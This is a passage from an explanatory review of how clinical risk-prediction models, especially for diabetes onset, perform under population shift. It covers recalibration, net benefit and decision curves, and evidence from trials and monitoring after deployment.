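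*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proposes a theory of when to expect a model's calibration or its AUC to hold in a new population. A prognostic model often predicts a later effect from its causes, such as age and weight. If the new population differs only in how common those causes are, the risk for each combination of inputs stays the same. A perfectly calibrated model therefore stays calibrated, but its AUC can change. A diagnostic model often predicts a disease from its effects, such as symptoms. If the disease becomes more common but looks the same in those who have it, the AUC stays the same but the model is no longer calibrated.

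Van Amsterdam tested part of this theory against 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The variance of the change in AUC was about eight times as large among prognostic models as among diagnostic ones, but only 11 of the models were diagnostic. The data also contained no calibration figures, so Van Amsterdam could not test the half of the theory that concerns calibration.

Models of diabetes onset fit the theory imperfectly. Age helps to cause diabetes, but a raised HbA1c is partly an effect of disease already developing, and populations also differ in unrecorded causes. Both AUC and calibration can therefore change. The theory is still useful for interpreting validation studies, because it implies that if neither measure changes, the new population may have been too similar to the original one to test the model.

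**Measurement and coding.** If a laboratory's readings run high, everyone's score rises, which doesn't change the ranking but adds more than 4,000 flags in the example. Random measurement error also makes the ranking less accurate. Clinicians may record the same information differently. In one study that Van Calster and colleagues describe, the proportion of patients with ovarian tumours recorded as having hormone therapy ranged from almost none to about 20% across 40 clinicians, partly because they disagreed about what counted. A model trained on careless measurements can also perform worse when measurement is more careful. If a region records fewer of its cases, a sound model will appear to overestimate risk there.

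Any of these changes can also happen over time within one hospital. EuroSCORE, a regression model, estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Patients were getting older, which raised the predictions, while surgery and aftercare were improving. A fixed threshold would probably have flagged a growing share of patients even though the death rate was falling. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline.

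A successful model can itself cause drift. If a prevention programme stops the disease from developing in 360 of the 1,640 true positives in the invented population, the PPV appears to fall from 18% to 14%, even though the original predictions were right about what would have happened without the programme.

### Two boosted models in new populations

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained an XGBoost model on 15,685 adults from NHANES, an American survey with physical examinations and blood tests. The model uses eight inputs that need no blood test, including age, BMI and physical activity. They then tested it on 1,285,783 people from BRFSS, an American telephone survey.

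| | NHANES, internal | BRFSS, external |
|---|---|---|
| People with diabetes | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| AUC | 0.794 | 0.717 |
| Sensitivity | 76.2% | 68.7% |
| Specificity | 69.5% | 67.2% |
| PPV calculated from the rows above | 36% | 24% |

The paper gives the internal PPV as 43.8%, but the sensitivity, specificity and prevalence it reports give 36%. The lower prevalence alone would have reduced the PPV from 36% to 28%, and poorer discrimination accounts for the rest of the drop.

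The probabilities were also too high. The tenth of BRFSS respondents with the highest predictions were all given probabilities above 50%, but only 40% to 45% of them had diabetes. The Brier score was 0.123, which is worse than the 0.115 that would have resulted from giving everyone a probability of 13.3%. Net benefit was negative at thresholds above about 18%, so flagging nobody would have been better.

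This is limited evidence about onset models. Both surveys are cross-sectional, so the model detects existing diabetes rather than predicting its onset. Pall and colleagues also used class weights, which raise predicted probabilities in any population, and they report no calibration results for NHANES. Some of the overestimation may therefore have already been present in NHANES.

The surveys also defined the outcome differently. In NHANES, people counted as having diabetes if they had diabetes-range blood results, reported a diagnosis or took diabetes drugs. BRFSS relied on reported diagnoses alone, so some people counted as false positives there may have had undiagnosed diabetes. Physical activity was one of the model's most influential inputs, and 25% of people in NHANES were recorded as active, compared with 76% in BRFSS. The team attributes this gap mainly to differences in how activity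 was measured. Performance can fall when several things change at once, as it did here, but the study does not measure how much each change contributed.

A study of kidney disease shows the opposite error. In *Identification and validation of a chronic kidney disease prediction model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a LightGBM model to predict which patients would move to a worse stage of kidney disease within three years of having a cancerous kidney removed. They trained it on 229 patients at one Chinese hospital and tested it on another 100 there and 320 from seven other hospitals. The disease progressed in 23.7% of patients at the first hospital and 45.6% at the others.

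The AUC barely changed, from 0.751 to 0.755, but the model now underestimated risk. Its calibration intercept was 0.61, so the true odds were on average about 1.8 times the predicted odds. The slope was 0.56, so the predictions were also too extreme. At the sensitivity and specificity reported for the seven hospitals, the model flagged 122 of 320 patients and missed 63 of the 146 whose disease progressed.

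The stable AUC offers limited reassurance, partly because the internal test had only 24 events and its AUC had a 95% interval of 0.64 to 0.86. The team also used results from the seven hospitals when choosing LightGBM over four other algorithms, so, as it acknowledges, those hospitals were not an independent test. The study excluded more than half of the patients initially screened, many because they lacked three years of follow-up or a kidney test at the right time. If patients with failing kidneys were more likely to return for tests, part of the difference in event rates could come from who remained in the study.

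Better evidence on onset comes from simpler models. *Predictive models of adverse outcomes of overweight or obesity* (Turchin, Shubina and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 regression models from one Massachusetts health system on 437,223 patients across the United States. The diabetes model ranked people well, with a concordance index (a version of the AUC for follow-up data) of 0.77. But diabetes was more common nationally, at 2.6 new cases per 100 person-years compared with 1.5 in the Massachusetts system, and the five-year calibration slope was 1.50. When predicted risk rose by 10 percentage points from one group to another, observed risk rose by about 15. The team, which includes employees of the drug company Eli Lilly, concluded that the models generalised, which is fair for the ranking. However, a service using a fixed five-year threshold would have missed people whose risk the model underestimated.

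### What systematic reviews find

Reviewers commonly judge such studies with PROBAST, a tool introduced in 2019. It covers the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, and a high risk of bias in any one of these areas makes the whole study high risk. Moons and colleagues updated it in 2025 as PROBAST+AI, which has 16 questions about model development and 18 about evaluation. A high risk of bias means that the reported performance may be wrong, often too favourable, although the model may still be good.

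In *Type 2 Diabetes Prediction Model in China*, Duan and Mat Nayan (2025) reviewed 20 studies of diabetes onset, six of which used XGBoost and four LightGBM. They rated 19 at high risk of bias, all at least partly because of the analysis. AUCs ranged from 0.728 to 0.977, but only one study included an external validation. Nine studies converted continuous measurements such as BMI into categories, which discards information.

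Prediabetes models have the same weakness. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies with 110 models and rated 12 of the studies at high risk of bias. Twenty-three of the studies were about detecting prediabetes that is already present, so they are only indirect evidence about onset models. Reported AUCs ranged from 0.49, no better than chance, to 0.999. The highest came from a study of 260 people and measured how well a model separated healthy people, people with prediabetes and people with diabetes, which is easier than finding prediabetes alone.

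Three of the studies used a blood measurement both as an input and to define the outcome. Others chose their inputs before cross-validation or gave too little detail to rule out leakage. Yet removing all 12 studies at high risk of bias lowered the median AUC only from 0.82 to 0.80. Nearly all the remaining studies also tested their models only on data from the same source as their training data, so a low risk of bias does not guarantee that a model will work elsewhere.

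Only one of the models had an independent external test. It identified prediabetes from photographs of the retina, and its AUC fell from 0.746 internally to 0.590 and 0.523 in two other cohorts. The other models might show similar drops if they were tested this way.

### Local recalibration

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is validated once and for all, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. Good results in dozens of places would be reassuring but could not guarantee a good result in the next. They object to calling a model "validated" just because its AUC passed 0.7 or 0.8 in a single study, and recommend validating a model locally before any service adopts it. They consider calibration usually more fragile than discrimination.

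A service can often repair calibration with its own data. In the example where everyone's odds halve, recalibration would lower all the predictions, and the 10% threshold would flag about 3,000 people instead of 9,320. About 500 of them would develop the disease, which gives a PPV of 17%. The service would find fewer cases than without recalibration, but it would no longer act on thousands of people whose true risk was below its threshold.

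*Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* (Fortuin‐de Smidt, Wennberg and colleagues, 2026) applied five existing diabetes scores to cohorts of Ghanaians, South Africans and Swedes. Most of the scores badly underestimated risk. In the Swedish cohort, the Finnish score predicted only 6 cases for every 100 that occurred. Adjusting the scores' intercept and slope reduced the average calibration error to at most 3.4 percentage points in every cohort and improved net benefit.

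The study may overstate how much recalibration helps, for two reasons. The scores were designed to predict diabetes, but the outcome also included prediabetes, so large errors before recalibration were inevitable. The team also tested the corrections on the same people it used to fit them. Even after recalibration, the scores were weak at ranking people by risk, with AUCs below 0.7.

*A TyG–UHR-based machine learning model for screening lean MAFLD* tests a boosted model more strictly, although the model detects existing fatty liver disease rather than predicting its onset. The researchers recalibrated it on some NHANES participants and tested it on others. The Brier score improved from 0.286 to 0.109, while the AUC fell slightly from 0.826 to 0.810. The calibration slope was still only 0.68 afterwards, so recalibration had only partly corrected the predicted probabilities.

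Whether to recalibrate depends on why the predictions are wrong. If one laboratory's readings run high, it is better to correct those readings than to adjust every patient's probability, because some patients were tested elsewhere. Van Amsterdam argues that the model may not need refitting if only the AUC has fallen and the cause is that the patients are more alike.

Recalibration also needs outcome data from the local population. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases for an external validation. At a five-year incidence of 4%, that means following 2,500 to 5,000 people, and the results describe people who entered at least five years ago. Collins and colleagues mention a compromise called temporal recalibration, which uses all the data to estimate the effects of the inputs but only the most recent period to estimate the baseline risk.

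Recalibration does not improve the ranking, so it would help little in the cohort where the retinal model's AUC was 0.523. After recalibration, almost everyone would get nearly the same probability, and a service would have little basis for choosing whom to test.

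## Measuring whether the model helps at the chosen threshold

A model can rank people well and still leave a health service worse off than it would be with no model. Net benefit checks for this by putting true and false positives on one scale, using the same judgement about harm and benefit that was used to set the threshold. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) proposed a way to evaluate models by net benefit using only the validation data and a range of reasonable thresholds.

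### Net benefit in the invented population

Let N be the number of people scored, TP and FP the numbers of true and false positives, and t the threshold that the harms and benefits justify:

net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor is the harm of a false positive as a fraction of the benefit of a true positive. At a threshold of 10% it is 0.1 / 0.9, or 1/9, because that threshold values one true positive as much as nine false positives. In the invented population, the calibrated model with a 10% cutoff produces 1,640 true positives and 7,680 false positives among 100,000 people:

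0.0164 − 0.0768 × 1/9 = +0.0079

Flagging no one always scores zero, since it brings neither benefit nor harm. The next table keeps the 1/9 weight and changes only who gets flagged.

| Who is flagged | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk of 50% or more (software default) | about 75 | about 50 | +0.0007 |
| Highest-risk 5% | 1,150 | 3,850 | +0.0072 |
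| Risk of 10% or more | 1,640 | 7,680 | +0.0079 |
| Risk of 4% or more (maximum Youden index) | 2,880 | 26,880 | −0.0011 |
| Everyone | 4,000 | 96,000 | −0.0667 |

With the Youden cutoff, the model is slightly worse than no model. Moving the cutoff from 10% to 4% finds 1,240 more cases, but the 19,200 extra false positives cancel the benefit of 2,133 true positives. If a flag led to a milder step, such as a single blood test that justified a threshold of 4%, each false positive would have a weight of 1/24 and the same flags would have a net benefit of +0.018.

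A net benefit of +0.0079 is equivalent to finding about 8 future cases per 1,000 people with no false positives. The model actually flags about 16 future cases and 77 other people per 1,000, and the harm of flagging those 77 cancels out the benefit of finding about 8.5 of the 16 cases. The highest possible net benefit is the incidence, 0.04, so the model achieves about a fifth of what perfect prediction would.

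The result is 8 future cases found per 1,000 people, not 8 prevented. If a lifestyle programme cuts onset by 22%, fewer than two of those 8 people would avoid or postpone the disease.

### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. Changing the threshold changes both who is flagged and how much weight false positives get. The graph also has a line for flagging everyone and a flat line at zero for flagging no one. The table gives four points on the curve for the invented population.

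| Threshold | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of flagging everyone | PPV | Incidence among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.026 | 0.020 | 7% | 1.0% |
| 4% | 0.018 | 0 | 10% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.008 | −0.067 | 18% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 0.003 | −0.200 | 30% | 3.4% |

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, connects the curve to the last two columns. The model beats flagging no one exactly when the PPV is above the threshold. It beats flagging everyone exactly when the incidence among unflagged people is below the threshold. The first rule follows from rewriting the formula:

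net benefit = share flagged / (1 − t) × (PPV − t)

At the 10% threshold, that is 0.0932 / 0.9 × (0.176 − 0.10), which again gives 0.0079. By the same rule, the Youden cutoff's score is negative because only 9.7% of the people it flags develop the disease, slightly less than the 10% that would justify acting on them.

The formula shows why decision curves approach zero at high thresholds, where few people are flagged. Hoessly suggests plotting PPV alongside the decision curve, because PPV can still be well above the threshold when the net benefit is too small to read off the graph. But PPV cannot replace net benefit, because a model that flags only ten people, all correctly, has a perfect PPV even though it helps almost no one.

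To compare strategies, a reader picks a threshold and looks for the highest line at that point. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, give an invented example of 100 men with raised prostate-specific antigen, 25 of whom have aggressive prostate cancer. A new blood marker is positive in 72 men, including 22 of the 25. At a threshold of 10%, using the marker to choose men for biopsy has a net benefit of 0.164, compared with 0.167 for biopsying all of them. The marker spares 28 men a biopsy but misses three cancers, which makes it slightly worse than biopsying everyone at this threshold but better above about 11%.

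According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019), a model with the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable thresholds is worth using whatever the patient's preferences. If its net benefit is highest in only part of the range, the model's benefit is unproven or limited to patients with certain preferences.

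### When a good ranking does harm

Unlike the AUC, net benefit depends on calibration. The class-weighted model described earlier and the calibrated model both have an AUC of 0.80, but at a nominal threshold of 10% the class-weighted model's net benefit is about −0.056, almost as bad as flagging everyone.

Predictions that are too low do harm at low thresholds. Suppose 2% is the right threshold for offering a blood test, but the model predicts a 2% risk for people whose true risk is 10% and underestimates everyone else's odds by the same factor. It then flags only 9,320 people, and 2.6% of those it doesn't flag develop the disease. Its net benefit is 0.015, compared with 0.020 for testing everyone.

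Vickers and colleagues describe a British validation in which QRISK, developed on UK data, had a higher net benefit than the older Framingham model for cardiovascular disease. At one widely used cutoff, the Framingham model's net benefit was zero or negative, so using it was no better than flagging no one. In the American survey data on existing diabetes described earlier, a boosted model with an AUC of 0.717 did worse than flagging no one at thresholds above about 18%.

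A model can beat both default strategies and still be miscalibrated enough to gain substantially from recalibration, as Mishra, McClelland and colleagues point out in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*. Recalibration can also be what makes a model useful. In the earlier example where everyone's odds of disease halve, it raises the original model's net benefit at the 10% threshold from almost exactly zero to about 0.002.

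Only errors that move people across the threshold affect net benefit. If a model assigned a 90% risk to everyone above a 10% threshold, its net benefit at 10% would stay the same. Those predictions would be adequate for sending out invitations automatically, but not for talking with a patient about their risk.

A model can also help on average while harming particular groups. An earlier version of Hoessly's paper, *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026), contains an invented example with 50 men and 50 women. The threshold is 50%, and the model predicts a risk of either 80% or 20% for each person.

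| Group | Predicted risk | People | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 10 | 40% |
| Women | 80% | 40 | 90% |
| Men | 20% | 40 | 10% |
| Women | 20% | 10 | 60% |

Across men and women together, the average true risk is 80% among people with a predicted risk of 80% and 20% among those with a predicted risk of 20%. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated overall, and it beats both default strategies. But the men it flags have a true risk below the threshold and the women it leaves out have a true risk above it, so it would be better to flag every woman and no men. A single decision curve for the whole population would not show either problem.

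### Expected cost and cost curves

Expected cost adds up the missed cases and false positives, each multiplied by its cost. If a missed case costs nine times as much as a false positive, the total per 1,000 people in the invented population is 289 with the 10% cutoff, 360 if the service flags no one, 370 with the 4% cutoff and 960 if it flags everyone. Net benefit ranks the four options in the same order. The total with the 10% cutoff is 71 lower than with flagging no one, and dividing that difference by nine again gives about 8 true positives per 1,000.

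The two methods can still lead to different cutoffs, because expected cost is usually calculated at whichever cutoff makes it lowest. Van Calster and colleagues show this with ADNEX, the diagnostic model for ovarian tumours. With the same nine-to-one ratio, the cutoff for net benefit is 10%, where net benefit is 0.44, slightly above the 0.43 for giving all the women advanced surgery. Expected cost is lowest at a cutoff of 6%, probably because ADNEX underestimated risk in these women, who had 23% more cancers than it predicted.

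Net benefit shows what happens if people take the model's probabilities at face value, so a service that plans to use the published probabilities needs this measure. Expected cost shows what the model could achieve with a cutoff adjusted to local data. It is likely to be too optimistic if the service chooses and tests the cutoff on the same patients.

A cost curve plots expected cost across different ratios of harm to benefit. One type, the Brier curve, sets the cutoff at the threshold implied by the costs, as a decision curve does. In the 2026 version of *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, Millard, Sperrin and colleagues proved that the two curves favour the same model at any given threshold.

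The two measures can disagree when someone adds up results from several thresholds, because they use the same ratio of costs at each threshold but scale the costs differently.

| Threshold | Decision curve: missed case | Decision curve: false positive | Brier curve: missed case | Brier curve: false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.11 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose model A finds 10 more cases per 1,000 than model B at a threshold of 10%, and B finds 15 more than A at 50%, with equal numbers of false positives at each threshold. B's advantage at 50% is larger than A's at 10% on the decision curve's scale (15 versus 10), but smaller on the Brier curve's scale (15 versus 18).

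This doesn't matter to a service with one threshold and one follow-up action, but it could if the same model guides both lifestyle advice and drug treatment, which have different thresholds. Millard and colleagues found that neither scale fits most such cases, and recommend working out the costs from the treatments involved. The area under the Brier curve is the Brier score, so a developer who selects a model by its Brier score also gives weight to thresholds that no clinic would use.

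The team also borrowed the "upper envelope" from cost curves. It is drawn above the decision curve and shows the highest net benefit the model could reach at each threshold if it were perfectly calibrated. For the class-weighted model at 10%, the envelope would be at +0.008 and the curve at −0.056. This gap comes from poor calibration, so the developer should recalibrate the model instead of looking for better predictors.

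### High risk and high benefit

Net benefit gives every true positive the same value, but people with the same risk may not gain equally from treatment. In standard decision curve analysis, the effect of treatment enters only through the threshold. Vickers and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of people, assumed to be as harmful as the heart attack the drug is taken to prevent. If the drug reduces everyone's risk by a tenth, it is worth taking at a risk of 10% or more, where the reduction is at least one percentage point. If it reduces risk by a fifth, the threshold is 5%.

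Now suppose the drug's effect differs between two patients. One has a risk of 20%, which the drug would reduce by a twenty-fifth, or 0.8 percentage points. The other has a risk of 8%, which the drug would reduce by a quarter, or 2 points. A 10% threshold selects the first patient, who can expect more harm than good, and leaves out the second, who would benefit. If the first patient has a heart attack, the validation study counts that patient as a full true positive.

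Risk is a good guide to benefit when treatment reduces everyone's risk by about the same fraction, because people at higher risk then gain more. The metformin results from the Diabetes Prevention Program give some support for using risk this way, although participants differed in which treatment lowered their risk the most.

The benefit and harm of acting can also change with age. Millard and colleagues discuss prostate biopsy, where older men have fewer years of life to gain from finding a cancer and a higher risk of complications. An older man may therefore need a higher threshold than a younger man with the same predicted risk.

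One remedy is to use different thresholds for such groups and calculate each group's net benefit separately. Vickers and colleagues also point to a version of decision curve analysis for models that predict how much treatment would lower a person's risk. Evaluating those models properly usually requires data from a randomised trial, since nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment. Most onset-prediction models come from health records, so their developers can show who is at high risk but not who would benefit most from treatment.

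### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the ratio of harm to benefit is subjective. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold has no basis in the real consequences of the action. Vickers and colleagues reply that researchers need only a plausible range of thresholds, and can check whether the conclusion holds across it. In their prostate example, a urologist would not do a biopsy if the risk were below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and cannot imagine many patients refusing a biopsy if their risk were above 20%. They add that if nobody can say whether a given risk is high or low, the model cannot guide a decision anyway. This is a good answer only if researchers choose the range for clinical reasons before they see the results.

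*Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* warns against recommending a threshold because the model did well there. If a model beats the alternatives only at thresholds between 30% and 40%, that is no reason for patients to wait for treatment until their risk reaches 30%. Plotting curves from 0 to 100% encourages this mistake, and can also make a model look useful because of its results at thresholds that no doctor would consider.

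Quoting a model's maximum net benefit is also misleading, because net benefit is normally highest at very low thresholds, where flagging everyone may do nearly as well. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) reports a maximum of about 0.020 for two models of five-year risk, tested on data from the Framingham heart study. It interprets this as 20 more people correctly identified per 1,000 than if no one were treated, with no more unnecessary interventions. In the invented population, the model has a net benefit of 0.026 at a threshold of 2%, but flagging everyone has a net benefit of 0.020.

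The standard calculation of net benefit doesn't account for limited capacity. If a prevention programme has only 5,000 places for the 9,320 people flagged at the 10% threshold, filling them at random lowers the net benefit from 0.0079 to 0.0042, while giving them to the people at highest risk lowers it only to 0.0072. Analysts can include the limit by counting only the people who get a place. They still have to add separately any harm to other patients whose appointments are displaced.

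Analysts can also subtract the burden of collecting the model's inputs from its net benefit. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people one would be willing to test to find a single case if the test were perfect. An answer of 30 gives a "test harm" of 1/30, or 0.033. A model that runs on existing records has almost no test harm. If the model in the invented population needed a new blood test for everyone, and a service would accept at most 100 tests per case, the harm would be 0.010, which is more than the model's net benefit of 0.008.

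Chance also affects the measured net benefit, especially when there are few cases. In a validation study of 1,000 people from the invented population, only about 40 would develop the disease, and the 95% confidence interval around a net benefit of 0.008 would run from just below zero to about 0.016. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives a method for calculating such intervals, and Hoessly recommends showing them.

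Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues argue against using confidence intervals and hypothesis tests to decide whether to adopt a model in *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (2023). They invent a study of 600 men in which a well-calibrated model for prostate biopsy has an AUC of 0.76. Compared with biopsying everyone, using the model at a threshold of 10% is equivalent to avoiding 9 biopsies per 100 men without missing any more cancers. This advantage is not quite statistically significant, and confirming it would take a study four or five times as large. At a threshold of 7.5%, confirming an advantage would take about 12,000 men, and at 5% even 250,000 would probably not be enough.

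Vickers and colleagues argue that a doctor must decide today whether to biopsy, so the option with the highest expected benefit is best even if the evidence is uncertain. They think uncertainty should determine whether to do more research, for example by estimating how much more data would improve decisions. The argument is strong when patients are already being biopsied and the model would spare some of them. It is weaker for a new screening programme, which a service can postpone and which costs money to set up and dismantle. They cite other statisticians who consider confidence intervals more important when the current policy is to treat no one.

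Errors in the outcome data are another problem, and a larger study does not remove them. If only 2,800 of the 4,000 future cases in the invented population receive a diagnosis code, as in the earlier example, the measured net benefit at 10% falls from 0.008 to 0.002. The model and its effect on patients are the same, but the calculation now counts 492 of its true positives as false positives.

Finally, the calculation assumes that people act on the flag, but Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that an anxious doctor may order a biopsy despite a low predicted risk. They suggest sometimes supplementing net benefit with studies of how a model changes decisions and patients' health.

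## Evidence and oversight once a model is in use

Researchers calculate AUC, calibration and net benefit by comparing stored predictions with recorded outcomes. These measures cannot show that using the model improves anyone's health. Health improves only if a clinician acts on the model's flag, the patient accepts the care offered, and that care works better than what the patient would have had anyway.

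The losses at each step multiply. At the 10% threshold in the invented population, a lifestyle programme that cuts onset by 22% would prevent or delay about 360 of the 1,640 flagged cases if everyone took part. If doctors act on only 60% of the flags and half of the patients they contact join, the programme would prevent or delay about 110. If doctors would have referred a third of those patients without the model, the model accounts for only about 70. The AUC in a retrospective validation would be 0.80 in all three situations.

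### Ways to study a model in use

A cautious service starts with silent running, in which the model scores live records but nobody sees the scores. This shows whether laboratory results arrive in time, how often inputs are missing and how many people the service would have to contact each week. Calibration is easiest to measure at this stage because nobody acts on the scores, so they cannot change patients' outcomes. But a model that predicts onset within five years needs five years of follow-up for that, and few services would wait so long. Silent running also cannot show how doctors and patients would respond to the scores.

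A before-and-after study compares outcomes in the years before and after a service introduces the model. It is inexpensive, but other things change over the same period. If the rate of onset falls from 4.0% to 3.6%, the cause could be the model, a new weight-loss drug or a change in who registers with the practices. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, warn of such time trends and simultaneous policy changes.

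Extra testing can also make a useful model look harmful at first. If 920 of the 4,000 future cases already have undiagnosed diabetes, as the UK Biobank figures suggested, and the model flags 41% of those 920, blood tests would add about 380 diagnoses in the first months. Recorded diabetes would jump even though nobody had developed the disease any sooner.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best test. Researchers randomly choose which clinicians or practices get access to the model, then compare average patient outcomes between the two groups. Randomising practices rather than patients matters because a doctor who sees flags for some patients may start to treat the others differently. The model can still score patients in the control practices without showing doctors the results, so researchers can identify the people it would have flagged there.

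Such trials need many more people when uptake is low. If every flagged person joined the programme, onset among them would fall from 17.6% to 13.7%. A trial would need about 1,400 flagged people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If only a third joined, the difference would shrink to 1.3 percentage points, and each group would need about 13,000. Randomising whole practices raises both group sizes further, because patients of the same practice tend to resemble one another.

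### What trials have found

PULsE-AI, a randomised trial in six English general practices published in 2022, shows how much uptake matters. A neural network searched medical records for patients likely to have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The practices invited flagged patients in the intervention group for an electrocardiogram (ECG), followed by two weeks of recordings at home.

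Of 906 flagged people, 255 (28%) had the tests, and 9.4% of those tested were diagnosed with atrial fibrillation or a related condition. Among 974 people in the control group whom the model would have flagged, 4.9% received such a diagnosis. But people who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline, so the fair comparison includes everyone flagged. Among all 906, the figure was 5.6%, and the difference from the control group could easily be due to chance. The trial mainly looked for existing disease, and it measured diagnoses rather than strokes.

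Neither ADDITION-Cambridge nor the Stockholm trial of kidney-test alerts, both described earlier, showed a benefit. ADDITION-Cambridge used a simple regression score to choose people for testing, and the Stockholm trial used no onset-prediction model.

None of these three trials tested gradient boosting. Wang and colleagues came closer to randomised evidence by applying a boosted model to the Diabetes Prevention Program, which had assigned treatments at random. But their analysis cannot show what happens when a clinic uses the model, because the participants had already volunteered and nobody acted on the model's scores.

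The shortage of such evidence extends well beyond onset prediction. In a 2026 editorial, *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues write that very few of the thousands of medical machine-learning models have been validated prospectively or have measurably affected patients' outcomes. They base this partly on reviews from 2020, so their claim may understate recent progress.

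### Prevented cases counted as errors

Once a service acts on the flags, the disease it prevents distorts the validation figures. If the programme prevents a flagged person's diabetes, the record shows a flag and no disease, which counts as a false positive. The next table shows what a follow-up study of the invented population would measure if everyone flagged took part. It assumes a 58% reduction in new diabetes cases, the three-year result from the Diabetes Prevention Program.

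| | No action | Programme cuts onset by 22% | Programme cuts onset by 58% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases in five years | 4,000 | 3,640 | 3,050 |
| Flagged people who develop the disease | 1,640 | 1,280 | 690 |
| Measured PPV | 18% | 14% | 7% |
| Measured sensitivity | 41% | 35% | 23% |
| Measured AUC | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Measured net benefit at 10% | +0.0079 | +0.0039 | −0.0027 |

In the last column, the programme prevents or delays 950 cases, nearly a quarter of the total, but every performance measure is at its worst. The measured net benefit is negative, so an analyst who saw only the flags and outcomes would conclude that the service should flag no one.

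Recalibrating on these data could undo the benefit. The programme that cuts onset by 58% lowers a 15% risk of diabetes to 6.3%. A recalibrated model would then give people with that original risk a probability of 6.3%, which is below the 10% threshold. The service would stop offering them the programme, and their risk would go back to 15%. The same would happen to everyone flagged with an original risk below about 24%. To avoid this, analysts have to record who received the programme and estimate each person's risk without it.

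Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result about calibration. In their setting, if a model is calibrated on past data and stays calibrated after deployment, either people get the same treatment as before or the treatment changed only for people on whom it has no effect. When a service acts on a model's flags and the model stays well calibrated, that is therefore a reason to check whether the action is working. In practice, a model can also stay calibrated because an effective programme offsets a rise in underlying risk.

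### A harmful model with a good AUC

The main result of van Amsterdam and colleagues concerns the opposite error, in which a model harms patients while its AUC holds steady or rises. In their example, a hospital wants to spare some people with advanced cancer the side effects of palliative radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only those with a good outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the people it would have helped.

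To illustrate the effect on the AUC, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Suppose also that radiotherapy makes no difference to the first group and doubles survival in the second.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
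| Total survivors | 100 | 80 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die, and the AUC rises because their deaths make the prediction of a poor outlook come true more often. In the team's simulations, harmful policies of this kind appeared even with moderate treatment effects, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

Whether a rise in AUC is good news depends on who received treatment before the model arrived and who receives it now.

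| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one treated | High-risk people treated | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Everyone treated | Only high-risk people treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone treated | Only people with a good outlook treated | Harmful | Beneficial |
| No one treated | People with a good outlook treated | Beneficial | Harmful |

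A new prevention programme for people at high risk matches the first row. It would cause harm only if it made the flagged people worse off, which is unlikely when trials have shown that the treatment works on average, though it could still harm a subgroup. The second row describes a more realistic danger for onset models. If a clinic used to test everyone and now tests only people with high scores, those with low scores may lose care that was helping them.

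The proofs cover a very simple case, in which the model has one yes-or-no input, either everyone or no one received treatment beforehand, and the mix of patients stays the same. Real clinics were already treating some patients, and their populations change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore offer the table as a way to look back at models that services adopted without proper testing, and do not recommend it for evaluating new ones. In ordinary practice, too, the AUC after deployment can't show whether patients are better or worse off unless it is combined with information about treatment.

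### What monitoring can still detect

Staff can detect some failures long before anyone develops the disease by tracking how many people the model flags. A service that scores 1,000 people a month at the 10% threshold should flag about 93 of them, and chance variation would usually leave the number between 75 and 111. If laboratory readings began to run high, as in the earlier example, the service would flag about 137, and staff could investigate within weeks. But the flag rate stays the same when the disease becomes rarer for reasons the model doesn't include, so tracking it would miss that change.

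Checking the inputs helps to find the cause of a change. If the share of people with an HbA1c result drops from 20% to 10% overnight, a broken data feed is more likely than a change in medical practice. A service can also count how many flags doctors open, how many patients attend and how many have raised blood sugar at the first test. Testing a random sample of unflagged people would show whether the model is missing more existing disease than expected.

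The service needs a comparison group to learn whether the model makes people healthier. If it can't introduce the model everywhere at once, it can add practices in random order and compare those that have the model with those still waiting. Analysts can also use the waiting practices to check calibration, because the model's flags have not altered outcomes there.

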